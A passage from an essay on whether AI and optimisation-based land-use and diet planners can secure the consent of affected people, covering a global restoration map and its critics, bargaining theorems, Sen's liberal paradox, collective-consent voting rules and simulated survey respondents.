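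The researchers present the planner as a proof of concept and say it needs finer data before anyone uses it for real decisions, so these limits don't make it a failure. UT Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use* is less careful, crediting the tool with "minimizing economic disruptions" and helping to improve people's everyday lives. The planner's basic measure of disruption is the share of land that changes use, so a hectare of a family's only rice field counts the same as a hectare of rough grazing.

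### What the planner may not touch

Young and colleagues put some land off limits. The planner can't alter primary vegetation, because nobody can replant it once it is gone. The planner also can't expand or demolish cities, because their needs are "dictated by other imperatives, and optimized by other decision makers".

Protecting primary forest reflects a judgement about nature, whereas the rule for cities reflects a judgement that someone else has authority over urban land. Farmers and village councils also make decisions about their land, but the planner has no such rule for them. There are sensible practical reasons for the difference, since cities cover little of the planet and hardly affect its carbon balance. Even so, the rule shows that a planner can easily represent "this is not ours to change", since the researchers only had to fix some of the numbers.

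The original search could remove any amount of cropland, so the researchers later ran another with food as a third objective, measured by the change in crops. Some of the new prescriptors beat the Perfect Heuristic on carbon, total change and crops together. The one they examine does so by removing slightly less cropland and more pasture. This helps protect the part of the food supply that comes from crops, but it moves the burden from people who grow crops to people who keep animals. No herder took part in that decision, and the planner could not have taken an objection into account because it has no variable for ownership or agreement.

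The seeding technique comes from *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024), which applied it to restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the paper's measures of success estimates how often a decision-maker with a fixed limit on strictness would choose a policy from each method. This measure forecasts acceptance by governments, not by the people living under the restrictions.

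More recent planners from other teams use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) also describes each cell by its shares of land types and moves land between them, this time to maximise the value of ecosystem services such as those of forests and wetlands. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans urban development and adds four components into a single weighted score. A weighted score leaves decision-makers less choice than a Pareto front, because the designers settle the trade-off before decision-makers see any plans.

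### A global map of places to restore

People were making plans like these before neural networks. The best-known recent example is a map by Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues (2020), in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration*. They divided the world into about 5.6 million squares, each about 5 kilometres across, and considered all 2.87 billion hectares that people had converted to crops or pasture. They then used linear programming, the kind of method that solves the textbook diet problem, to find the best places to restore, judged by extinctions avoided, carbon absorbed and cost. Restoring the best 15%, about 430 million hectares and an area larger than India, could avoid 60% of expected extinctions and absorb 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

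Strassburg and colleagues also calculated the cost of spreading the work more evenly. These results compare two ways of doing so with the plan in which the optimiser could choose land anywhere:

| Rule for the 15% | Biodiversity benefit | Climate benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country restores 15% | 28% lower | 29% lower | 52% higher |
| Each square restores 15% | 67% lower | 49% lower | 92% higher |

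Equal shares greatly reduce the benefits because they ignore where restoration does the most good. In further runs, each country or square gave up only as much farmland as higher yields on the rest could make up for. The national version came within 3% of the original benefits, and the version for individual squares lost only 12% of the biodiversity benefit. This promising compromise assumes that farmers close 75% of the gap between their present yields and attainable ones. That change in behaviour is unexplained, like the diets that modellers enter by hand.

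In *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022) argued that policymakers should not use the map in its current form. They asked who lives in the priority areas, who bears the burden and who decides. An earlier map of forest restoration opportunities covered land where 295 million people live, many of them Indigenous or without secure rights. The new map marks most of the Indian state of Kerala as a priority, although 33 million people live there and its farms, which mix trees with crops, are already rich in wildlife and carbon.

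Their criticism of the cost measure is the most damaging, because it identifies a bias in the optimisation. Strassburg and colleagues estimated farmers' losses from the commercial value of crops and livestock. Suppose that restoring a large farm or a smallholding would benefit nature equally. The large farm earns $400 a hectare. The smallholding earns $80 a hectare from sales and also grows food that would cost the family $350 a hectare to replace. The smallholder would lose $430 a hectare, but the model counts only $80, so it ranks the smallholding first for restoration. The poorer the farmer, the higher the model ranks the land, and poor farmers are also the least able to defend their land in court.

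According to the Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *The risks of overstating the climate benefits of ecosystem restoration* (2022), Doelman and Stehfest objected that the map assumes only 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground on converted land. Landscapes that mix trees with crops hold much more, so restoring them would add less carbon than the map suggests. Doelman and Stehfest also calculated that the plan would restore about half of all farmland in Southeast Asia, Central Africa, the Caribbean and Mesoamerica. Strassburg and colleagues dispute these carbon estimates.

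The map-makers had acknowledged leaving out land tenure, social equity and cultural priorities, which they said local and regional decision-making should address. They defended this choice in a reply to Fleischman and colleagues. Their central argument was that absorbing carbon and avoiding extinctions are clearly good and costs are clearly bad, but deciding whether a social or cultural factor should raise or lower an area's priority "can be arbitrary" (quoted in Bocchi 2024, *Metrics in biodiversity conservation and the value-free ideal*). Bocchi, a critic of the map, answers that selecting those three criteria was already a value judgement.

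Bocchi is right about that, but the reply still points to a real problem. It is not obvious whether a planner should move an Indigenous community's land up or down the list. One reason to move it down is that restoration projects have a history of evictions. *Land tenure regimes influenced long-term restoration gains and reversals* suggests a reason to move it up, at least in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, where Indigenous lands and land-reform settlements produced 95,568 hectares of lasting restoration between 1985 and 2022, often with little or no funding. The right answer depends on what each community wants, so planners should ask, and the map should show the question. If consent is a condition for going ahead, the planner doesn't have to decide whether Indigenous land should rank higher or lower.

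A plan can also include more about people than the global map did. *Optimizing restoration*, a plan for India, reports how far the benefits of restored forest would reach socially and economically disadvantaged people. This is valuable to a government, but people can benefit from a forest they never agreed to.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Strassburg and colleagues wrote that planning must incorporate the "free, prior and informed preferences" of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The usual phrase is "free, prior and informed consent". The difference matters because a planner can trade preferences off against carbon, whereas consent is a constraint, as it is in medicine.

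*A Policy Analysis of Biodiversity Offsetting* describes free, prior and informed consent as the right of Indigenous peoples to give or withhold consent for any action affecting their lands, territories or rights. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation, "prior" means before anyone authorises or begins the work, and "informed" means that the community knows what the project would do and its risks. Unlike a patient, who consents alone, the community decides together through its own institutions. Members may disagree, which raises the problem of how a group can consent at all.

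The best-known statement of the right to free, prior and informed consent is in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It prohibits relocation without this consent. For other projects affecting Indigenous land, it requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether a community's refusal is enough to stop a project. The declaration is not a binding treaty, so its force depends largely on national law and lenders' policies.

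Practice has often fallen short of it. Fleischman and colleagues point to REDD+, an international scheme that rewards countries for protecting and restoring forests. Its social safeguards did not prevent human rights abuses or the dispossession of Indigenous people. Bocchi cites an estimate that conservation projects have displaced between 900,000 and 14.4 million people in Africa. Such a wide range suggests that displacements were rarely recorded. According to *Global analysis of constraints to natural climate solution implementation*, concern about unfair effects on people was the second most widespread obstacle to using land to slow climate change. It appeared in 61 countries, and reforestation accounted for nearly 90% of the recorded cases.

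Many people affected by a land-use plan don't have this right. It belongs to Indigenous peoples, although many conservation organisations extend it to other local communities. A landowner in Iowa doesn't need it because property law already allows her to refuse most offers. A tenant or a herder with only customary access may have neither protection. Marshall, Waite and colleagues (2023), in *Fifteen essential science advances needed for effective restoration*, warn that where tenure is unclear or disputed, restoration without prior consent may amount to a land grab.

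Fleischman and colleagues also have a demanding view of when "prior" begins. They argue that people must help shape the global agenda, not only how their district carries it out. If consultation starts after a map has appeared in a leading journal, marginalised people have to argue against priorities that powerful institutions have already adopted. This seems right, because a map attracts funding, and a village that says no then appears to be obstructing a plan, although with earlier involvement it might have proposed one.

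But people can validly consent only to a particular act, and a red area on a world map doesn't show whose fields in Kerala would change, what would grow there or what anyone would receive. Representatives can help choose the objectives and the measure of cost, which might have corrected the bias against smallholders. That would make the map fairer, but the people on the land would still have to agree later to any project on it.

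### What happens when someone asks the landowners

Most computer-drawn plans for nature reserves assume that all the land in a region is available to buy. For *Land managers' willingness-to-sell defines conservation opportunity for protected area expansion* (2011), Knight, Grantham and colleagues interviewed 48 land managers in the Eastern Cape province of South Africa and mapped the ten who would be willing to sell.

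The region had 19 types of vegetation, and the plan aimed to protect a set share of each. Knight and colleagues excluded the land of unwilling managers and counted how many of the 19 targets the remaining land could still meet.

| Share of each vegetation type to protect | Types that could reach it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 1 |

Even the 10% target could not be met for 12 of the 19 types. A plan based on biology alone would have looked complete, but the conservation agency would have discovered the gaps only as refusals came in. It might also have spent money on sites that were useful only as parts of a network it could never finish.

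Forty-eight managers in one province are a small sample, and what people tell an interviewer about selling may differ from what they do when they get an offer. The managers' answers also don't represent the views of farm workers or tenants, who could lose a job or a home when an owner sells willingly. Still, the study compares the best plan overall with the best plan that the people who control the land would accept, which neither the AI planner nor the global map does.

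Knight and colleagues then assumed that a higher price would persuade the unwilling managers. Buying all the land would have cost between 6.20% and 30.67% more than 2006 land prices. If that is right, missing consent in this region was mostly a matter of money, and the extra amount needed was fairly small.

### Why paying people may not close the gap

Economists often judge a plan by a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A plan passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Suppose turning a valley into forest is worth $10 million to the rest of the world and costs the valley's farmers $6 million. The winners could pay the farmers $6 million and keep $4 million, so the plan passes even if they pay the farmers nothing.

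The case for restoration often rests on whether the winners could compensate the losers. Strassburg and colleagues calculate that a carbon price of $10 to $15 a tonne would cover the costs of restoring up to 45% of converted land. This shows that the money could exist, but not that any of it would reach a farmer in Kerala. The test also depends on measuring losses correctly. If the smallholder's loss of $430 a hectare is recorded as $80, a plan can pass even though the winners could not afford to compensate her.

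Actual payment is better than hypothetical payment, but payment alone isn't consent. A government that takes a field and sends its owner a cheque has compensated her without asking her permission. The obvious solution is to make her an offer she can refuse, as the regional government would if it paid farmers who agreed to halve their herds. Voluntary offers have their own difficulties, even when everybody could gain.

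One person whose agreement may be missing is the hold-out, an owner who refuses to sell in order to get a higher price. Suppose a conservation trust wants to flood a valley to restore a wetland, which works only if it owns all ten farms there. Each owner would accept $100,000, and the wetland is worth $1.5 million to the trust, so a deal would create $500,000 in gains to share. Once the trust has spent $900,000 on nine farms that it can't resell, it would be willing to pay up to $1.5 million for the tenth. Every owner would therefore like to be the last to sell, and the project may never start. The trust can offer contracts that take effect only if all ten owners sign, but each owner can still threaten not to sign unless she gets most of the $500,000. Hold-outs have less power when another farm can replace theirs, so an optimiser that concentrates its plan in a few irreplaceable places gives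 the owners there more power.

The trust also doesn't know what each owner would accept. Lennox and Armsworth (2013) note that landowners know more than conservation groups about what a restriction would cost them, so they can demand more than the minimum they need. Public data are only a rough guide. *The cost of buying land for protected areas in the United States*, based on nearly 36,000 purchases, found that farmland values help predict how costs vary but are not a good estimate of the cost itself.

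Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of ignorance can defeat a voluntary deal even with only one owner and one buyer. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- There is one seller with one indivisible item, and one buyer.
- Each knows privately what the item is worth to them, and knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values.
- The two values are independent and vary continuously, and their ranges overlap, so either person might value the item more.
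- Both care only about their expected gain in money.

Under the theorem, no procedure for deciding whether a sale happens and at what price can then guarantee all four of these conditions: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, both take part voluntarily, neither can gain by misrepresenting what the item is worth to them, and no outsider has to contribute money.

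Suppose a field is worth $45,000 to a farmer and $60,000 to the trust. The farmer has no reason to exaggerate if the price he receives doesn't depend on what he claims, so the procedure could pay him the trust's stated value, $60,000. Likewise, the trust has no reason to understate its value if it pays the farmer's stated value, $45,000. Both can then safely tell the truth and the sale goes ahead, but someone has to supply the missing $15,000. The shortfall arises because keeping both sides honest requires giving each of them the full $15,000 gain from the sale, and the sale creates only $15,000 in total.

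Without a subsidy, both sides shade their offers. Suppose that each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000. The farmer and the trust submit sealed offers, and if the trust's offer is at least as high as the farmer's asking price, they trade halfway between. In the standard equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone,

trust's offer = ⅔ × its value + $8,333

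farmer's asking price = ⅔ × his value + $25,000.

If the field is worth $60,000 to the trust and $45,000 to the farmer, the trust offers about $48,333 and the farmer asks for $55,000, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. Under these rules, a sale happens only if the field is worth at least $25,000 more to the trust than to the farmer. About 44% of the sales that would benefit both sides never happen. The lost sales are those with the smallest gains, so the procedure still captures about 84% of the possible benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case.

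Real land deals often don't meet the theorem's conditions. If everyone knows that the field is worth more than $50,000 to the trust and less than that to the farmer, a fixed price of $50,000 works perfectly. Competition among many buyers and sellers also reduces the loss. Compulsory purchase avoids the problem altogether, but only by dropping the requirement that the owner takes part voluntarily.

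More importantly for consent, a refusal is a failure under the theorem only if a sale would have benefited both sides. If a farmer would not leave his family's land for less than $2 million and the trust values it at $60,000, the efficient outcome is no sale. The restoration plan looked optimal only because the planner left out what the land was worth to him. If he would secretly have accepted $45,000, both sides have missed a deal they wanted. Some owners would refuse any sum, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because it assumes that everyone has a price.

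All of these owners give the same answer to an offer of $40,000. Some of the 38 Eastern Cape managers who were unwilling to sell may have been waiting for a better price, while others may have meant to stay at any price. The estimate that a premium of at most 31% would buy all the land is based on the assumption that all 38 were waiting for a better price.

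## How can a planner work out which options a group consents to?

A farmer who refuses to sell her field can keep it while her neighbours sell theirs. A regional plan to halve meat consumption through a meat tax is different, because the tax applies to everyone or to no one. Residents can consent to it only as a group, so a planner needs a rule for combining their separate answers into one.

### Why individual consent is not enough

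Automated systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail raise the same difficulty. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) conclude that the consent of the people subject to such systems often can't make the systems legitimate. Consent has to be informed, but people may not know that a system is in use, and companies keep its workings secret. Better explanations would help, but some people would still be unable or unwilling to follow them.

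Consent also has to be voluntary, so a person needs a reasonable alternative. A defendant can't choose a court that ignores risk scores. A borrower may find that every lender uses automated scoring. A school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away to reach every morning. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system they never agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can at best legitimise low-stakes systems.

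Similarly, an office worker who dislikes a meat-free canteen can go to a sandwich shop, but a hospital patient or a child on free school meals has to eat what the kitchen serves.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which everyone has equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Elected bodies would set those limits and leave technical choices to experts, much as a parliament licenses insurers without setting each premium. Accuracy cannot replace this authorisation, just as being able to invest a friend's money better than the friend does not entitle someone to invest it. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that real democracies only approximate equal influence, because money and education are unequal.

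Authorisation of this kind rules out some plans but doesn't identify which of the remaining plans people accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific method for personal data, "consent assemblies", in which small panels of the public deliberate and then collectively give or refuse consent. The paper's reasons also apply to diet. Nobody can collect every person's consent, the harms often fall on whole communities, and informing everyone properly is impractical. But members may still disagree after deliberating, so an assembly also needs a decision rule.

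### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always both let each person decide her own personal matters and follow every preference that everybody shares.

Suppose Ann and Ben each eat either beans or beef. Ann prefers beans for herself, but she worries about Ben's heart and cares even more about what he eats. Ben prefers beef for himself, but he is convinced that Ann is anaemic and cares even more about what she eats. They rank the four possible dinners like this, with 1 as the best:

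| Dinner | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both eat beans | 1 | 4 |
| Ann eats beef, Ben eats beans | 2 | 2 |
| Ann eats beans, Ben eats beef | 3 | 3 |
| Both eat beef | 4 | 1 |

Ben has the final say over his plate. If Ann is eating beans, he prefers beef, which rules out the dinner where both eat beans. Ann has the final say over hers. She prefers beans whatever Ben eats, which rules out both dinners where she eats beef. The only dinner left is the one where Ann eats beans and Ben eats beef, which is what would happen if they both ordered for themselves. But both of them prefer the dinner where Ann eats beef and Ben eats beans, so the principle of following shared preferences rules out the last dinner too.

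Sen's theorem is general. No rule for making social choices from people's preferences can do all of the following:

- work whatever preferences people happen to have
- prefer one option to another whenever everybody does
- give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

Planners routinely discard any plan that is worse than another for everyone. If a planner treated Ann's satisfaction and Ben's as two objectives, the dinner they would freely choose would not be on the Pareto front. The planner could recommend that the bean-lover eat beef and the beef-lover eat beans, and correctly report that both prefer this to the dinner they would choose themselves.

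A planner could ignore meddlesome preferences, so that Ann's opinion counts only for her own plate. This works if she objects to Ben's beef because of his heart, which is mainly his business. It works less well if she objects because of emissions, since if Ben's beef helps to warm the climate her children will live in, her objection is about harm to others. Alternatively, the planner could let Ann and Ben make a deal. If they agree to swap dinners, each has used their own authority and nobody has overruled them. But preferring a swap isn't the same as agreeing to one, and both would be tempted to cheat at home.

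*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the problem to another account of freedom, the philosopher Philip Pettit's republicanism, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. It argues that ruling out awkward preferences doesn't easily solve the problem there either. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a version of the impossibility result in which people may describe and understand the same options differently.

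For the regional plan, the lesson is to settle what is private, such as what each household cooks, before asking the group anything.

### A model of collective consent

For the questions that do belong to the group, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct answer so far. Each voter reports a utility for every plan, a number for how good she thinks it is, and an approval set, the plans she finds acceptable. Each voter has her own cut-off and must approve exactly the plans whose utility reaches it. Asking for both reports is useful because two people can rank five plans identically even though one would accept all of them and the other none.

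The result is the set of plans that the group consents to, which may include all, some or none of the plans considered. Unlike an ordinary election, this process doesn't have to produce a winner, so someone still has to choose from the set. A planner could use consent as a constraint and then pick the plan with the best score among those that pass.

Dong and colleagues consider three reasons to treat a plan as lacking a group's consent: too few people approve it, it comes at the expense of a united minority, or a clearly better plan is available. They define a rule for each reason and then combine the rules.

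The simplest rule is an approval threshold, under which a plan passes if at least a fixed share of voters, such as 50%, approve it. Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few mild conditions, it is the only kind of rule that judges each plan independently of the others. Its weakness is that it treats a united group with a strong objection the same as scattered people who mildly dislike a plan for unrelated reasons.

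The disapproval veto core protects united minorities. It adapts the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 to give every group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group blocks a plan if none of its members approve it and

share of plans that every member prefers to it > 1 − (group size ÷ number of voters).

A group with 40% of the voters must therefore prefer more than 60% of the menu to the plan it wants to block. The members also have to agree on which plans are better. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that without this condition, every plan can be blocked. Suppose one voter ranks three plans a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each can block the plan they rank last. If they could also act together without agreeing on an alternative, they would block b, since each prefers another plan to it.

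The approval-weighted veto core uses the same formula but replaces the number of voters with the number who approve the plan. It also blocks any plan that nobody approves. Opponents therefore have more power when a plan has fewer supporters, and a plan fails if more than half the voters disapprove of it.

A planner can find the disapproval Smith set by comparing plans two at a time. A voter sides with plan c over plan d if she approves of c but not d, or if she disapproves of both but prefers c. A plan belongs to the set if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other plan. When some plans have everyone's approval, the set contains only those plans.

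### Six in favour, four against

Suppose ten residents consider five plans, and plan A halves meat consumption. Six residents approve of A, while the other four disapprove of it and rank it last.

Plan A passes a 50% threshold because six of the ten people approve of it. The disapproval veto core excludes A because the four who disapprove prefer all four other plans to it. Those plans make up 80% of the menu, and the four can block A if they prefer more than 60% of the menu to it. The approval-weighted veto core also excludes A, but its bar is lower. Because A has six supporters, the four need to prefer only more than 1 − 4/6, or 33%, of the menu to it.

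Whether A is in the Smith set depends on the other plans. If the six residents approve only A, then A wins every comparison by at least six to four and is the only plan in the set, even though the other four rank it last. If all ten residents approve better vegetarian food in public canteens, that plan beats A.

Whether 40% of a group should be able to block what the other 60% want seems to depend on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, discuss a group split 60 to 40. They think the majority's favourite is a good choice for president, because a president constantly opposed by 60% of the public could achieve little. But if the group is choosing a meeting time, the majority's favourite would leave the hall half empty, and if it is choosing a settlement to an armed conflict, the majority's favourite probably wouldn't stop the violence. A meat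 tax seems closer to the election, since those who lose can pay it and campaign for its repeal. Closing the farms of a united minority looks more like the settlement.

The approval-weighted version may give large minorities too much power over the rest of the group. If everyone else supports every plan, a minority of 10% can block the 11% of a long menu that it likes least, which is close to its share of the voters. A minority of 40% can block the 67% it likes least. Dong and colleagues, however, see this as a sensible path from proportional protection to majority rule.

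### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In the first, people ranked four AI-generated answers to each of several hundred ethical questions and could flag answers as unacceptable. The second contains simulated elections, and the third contains surveys from real political elections. The fourth uses 301 people's priorities for allocating donated kidneys. The fifth is based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, with 137 countries as the voters.

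The table shows how often two of the rules broke a principle they were not designed for.

| Dataset | Cases | 50% threshold passed an option that a united minority could block | Disapproval veto core passed an option with less than half the approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated elections | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
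| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted veto core made neither mistake in any case, and Dong and colleagues had already proved that it couldn't. The other methods' failures are more informative because they show that majority support and minority protection conflict often enough to matter. In the kidney data, the disapproval veto core typically let through at least one option that only about 8% of voters approved.

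The approval-weighted veto core still included options that not everyone approved of, even when options that everyone approved of were available. Applying the disapproval Smith set to its results fixes this, but leaves little more than one option per case in the kidney data.

These datasets contain less consent than the model assumes. People who looked at AI answers could flag the unacceptable ones but didn't have to, and the researchers counted every unflagged answer as approved. In the kidney and Moral Machine data, nobody approved or rejected any of the options. The researchers generated the options at random and estimated which ones each voter would approve from the weight that voter gave to various features. In the political surveys, many voters ranked only their favourites, so Dong and colleagues recommend asking people about their least preferred options too. A government that used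 these rules would have to ask about approval directly.

### Who writes the menu

Under all these rules except the approval threshold, a plan's result depends partly on which other plans are on the menu. In the example of the ten residents, suppose the planner adds four near-copies of A that differ only in their start dates, bringing the menu to nine plans. The four opponents rank all five versions of A at the bottom and happen to put them in the same order.

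| Version of A, from least to most disliked | Share of the menu the four prefer to it | Disapproval veto core (blocks above 60%) | Approval-weighted veto core (blocks above 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | Passes | Blocked |
| Second | 56% | Passes | Blocked |
| Third | 67% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fourth | 78% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fifth | 89% | Blocked | Blocked |

Two versions of the plan to halve meat consumption now have the group's consent under the disapproval veto core, although nobody has changed their mind about halving it. If the four opponents didn't care about start dates and rated all five versions equally, all five would pass, because the opponents would prefer only the four other plans to any of them. Under the approval-weighted rule, it takes more versions of A for one to pass. With eight versions on a menu of twelve, the opponents prefer only a third of the menu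 to the version they dislike least, so that version passes.

The result would be sensible if the five versions differed substantially, for example in how much they paid farmers. The minority would strike out the three harshest versions and live with one of the milder two. But when the versions are near-copies, the two that remain are almost the same as the three the minority struck out.

An optimiser that reports its hundred best plans will often include many versions of the same plan without anyone intending it, because small changes to a good plan usually produce another good one. Dong and colleagues vary the length of the menu from 5 to 50 options in simulated elections, and the disapproval veto core passes a steady 55% to 60% of the options. But the options they add are new ones, and they don't discuss copies.

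Research on elections has studied the problem for longer. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) considers a rule under which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Any losing candidate can win under this rule if enough copies of them are added. If four people rank A last, five versions of A are enough, because at least one version will have no votes against it.

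Some voting rules are unaffected by perfect copies, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. But Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that with four or more candidates, three well-known rules of this kind can lose this property when the copies are even slightly imperfect. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating groups and figure-skating competitions, the more closely two candidates resembled perfect copies, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result.

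In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) doubt that a rule should ignore copies of an option. Suppose a language model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Under a rule that ignores copies, the 99 count as one, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under a proportional veto, the minority can block the insult because the insult is only one of the 100 statements.

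Their solution is to give each option a weight and measure how much weight a group prefers, rather than how many options. If the five versions of A shared the weight of a single plan, the four opponents would again prefer at least 80% of the menu, by weight, to each of them, and the disapproval veto core would block all five. This seems the best repair available, but it shifts the dispute to how the weights are set. Chooi and colleagues say voters must find the weighting broadly acceptable. One suggestion is to pick residents at random and add an option written from each one's point of view, so that the menu reflects the population instead of the optimiser.

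Adding extreme options to the menu can weaken a veto, just as adding copies can. Suppose the menu is every possible cut in meat from 0% to 50%, and the four opponents always prefer a smaller cut. They can block everything above 30%. If the planner extends the menu to 100%, the extreme cuts use up their veto. They can then block only cuts above 60%, so they can no longer block the 50% cut, the option they liked least on the first menu.

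A menu can also give objectors too much power. Suppose the planner adds a leaflet about vegetables, which barely reduces emissions but has the approval of all ten residents. If no other plan has unanimous approval, the disapproval Smith set contains only the leaflet, so one person's disapproval is enough to exclude a far more effective plan.

The length of the menu also affects which groups can block a plan. On a menu of five plans with equal weights, a group needs more than 20% of the voters to block even its least favourite plan under the disapproval veto core. Cattle farmers might be 2% of the region and have the most to lose, but they could block nothing. On a long enough menu, a single voter can block a plan. Dong and colleagues give an example that needs eleven plans when there are ten voters. Nine voters approve each of the first ten plans, and the remaining voter, a different one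 each time, ranks it last. Nobody approves the eleventh plan or ranks it last. Each voter can block one plan, so the disapproval veto core contains only the eleventh, which nobody approves. The approval-weighted veto core excludes that plan too and is empty, even though ten plans have 90% approval.

Long lists of options are also hard to vote on. Chooi and colleagues propose drawing a random sample of options and having randomly chosen people take turns removing the one they like least until one remains. The sample doesn't need to grow with the population. But their formula gives a sample size of about 10,800 options for 95% confidence that no group's case for a veto exceeds the requirement by more than ten percentage points, and the first person would have to pick their least favorite from all of them. In their tests, a related veto rule did almost perfectly with samples of only 20 options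 and 20 voters, although the voters were simulated by a language model.

### Who counts as a voter

The regional plan also affects people who don't live in the region. Suppose ten people abroad, whose coast is flooding, join the ten residents as voters, and all ten newcomers approve A. Support for A rises to 80%, and its four opponents are now 20% of the voters. To veto A, they must prefer more than 80% of the original five plans to it. They prefer exactly 80%, so A passes the disapproval veto core.

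Now suppose the ten newcomers also disapprove of A but rank it second of the five plans. Support for A falls to 30%, but A still passes, because the four are again too small a group to block it alone and the newcomers rank only one plan above A, which is too few to help them. Under the disapproval veto core, more opposition can therefore turn a refusal into consent. Dong and colleagues regard this as a possibly serious flaw and prove that the approval-weighted version avoids it. That version still blocks A in both cases, though 14 approving newcomers would be enough for A to pass.

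The outcome can therefore depend on who gets to vote. One common principle includes everyone a decision affects, while another includes only those who have to obey it. The first gives people on flooded coasts a say, but would also let much of the world vote on one region's canteens. The second leaves out the people whom the emissions harm most. It may be better to divide the question, because people abroad have a strong claim to a say in how much the region emits, but a much weaker claim to a say in whether it cuts emissions through diet or through its cement works.

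Future people can't report a utility or approve anything, so any numbers a planner enters for them are someone else's estimates and don't establish their consent. Giving each future person a vote would also leave living people almost powerless. If the ten residents voted alongside 990 future people, the four opponents would have 0.4% of the votes and would need to prefer more than 99.6% of the menu to A in order to block it. A government could instead give a representative of future generations a fixed share of the votes, though any particular share would be hard to defend. It seems more honest to protect future people with a constraint, such as a limit on total emissions that every plan must meet to reach the menu.

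### Carrying on as before is also a plan

If a patient refuses an operation, the doctor leaves her body alone, but existing policies continue when residents refuse a new plan. A region whose residents reject a plan to cut meat consumption still subsidises beef, serves the same canteen meals and emits the same greenhouse gases. The planner therefore has to include carrying on as before among the options.

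Leaving the current policy off the menu can produce a false report of consent. The disapproval veto core always passes at least one plan, even if all ten residents reject everything on the menu because they would rather keep things as they are. If the planner adds the current policy and all ten rank it first, together they can block every other plan.

The current policy may also fail the test. Suppose it is one of the original five plans, and the six residents who support A disapprove of it and rank it last. Because they make up 60% of the voters, they can block it if they prefer more than 40% of the menu to it. They prefer the other four plans, which are 80% of the menu, so they block it. The other four residents block A. If none of the remaining three plans passes under the approval-weighted veto core, the group consents to nothing, and the region keeps a policy that six in ten people reject.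 A planner that tested only the new plans would report that all of them lacked consent, and readers might conclude that everyone could accept doing nothing.

High approval thresholds favour current policy in the same way. If a new plan needs approval from two thirds of voters, A fails with 60%, and a current policy with 40% approval stays in place without having to meet any threshold.

Ianovski and Kondratev describe a procedure, proposed by the economist Dennis Mueller in 1978, that gives current policy no such advantage. Each voter proposes one option, current policy is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. The one option left need not be current policy.

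There are reasons to give current policy some advantage anyway. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers that have already gained legitimacy don't need to gain it again, and a farmer who borrowed for a barn under the old rules has a fair complaint if they change suddenly. But these reasons are stronger for a subsidy that an elected parliament approved recently than for one that has continued for decades because nobody reviewed it. A planner could show when and how each part of the current policy was last approved. It should also forecast the results of continuing current policy, as it does for every other plan, since a resident who approves of today's diet hasn't necessarily approved of the climate and food prices that would come with it in 2050.

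## Can predicted, hypothetical or persuaded agreement stand in for consent?

Asking a whole region to judge every plan on a menu takes time and money. A planner could instead forecast what residents would say, work out what they would say if they were better informed, or talk to them until they agree. Language models have made all three methods much cheaper, but it is less clear whether any of them produces consent.

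### Simulating the public

In silicon sampling, researchers describe a person to a language model, for example a 45-year-old woman in a small town who votes conservative, and prompt it to answer a survey as she would. A planner could repeat this for a thousand invented residents and complete a poll on halving meat consumption in one afternoon.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) reports the best-known favourable result. It simulated 1,052 real people using interviews about their lives. The simulations matched people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of her answers and her simulation matches 68% of her original answers, the score is 85%. But *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a score of 74% for simulations given only demographic facts, so most of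 the accuracy did not depend on the interviews.

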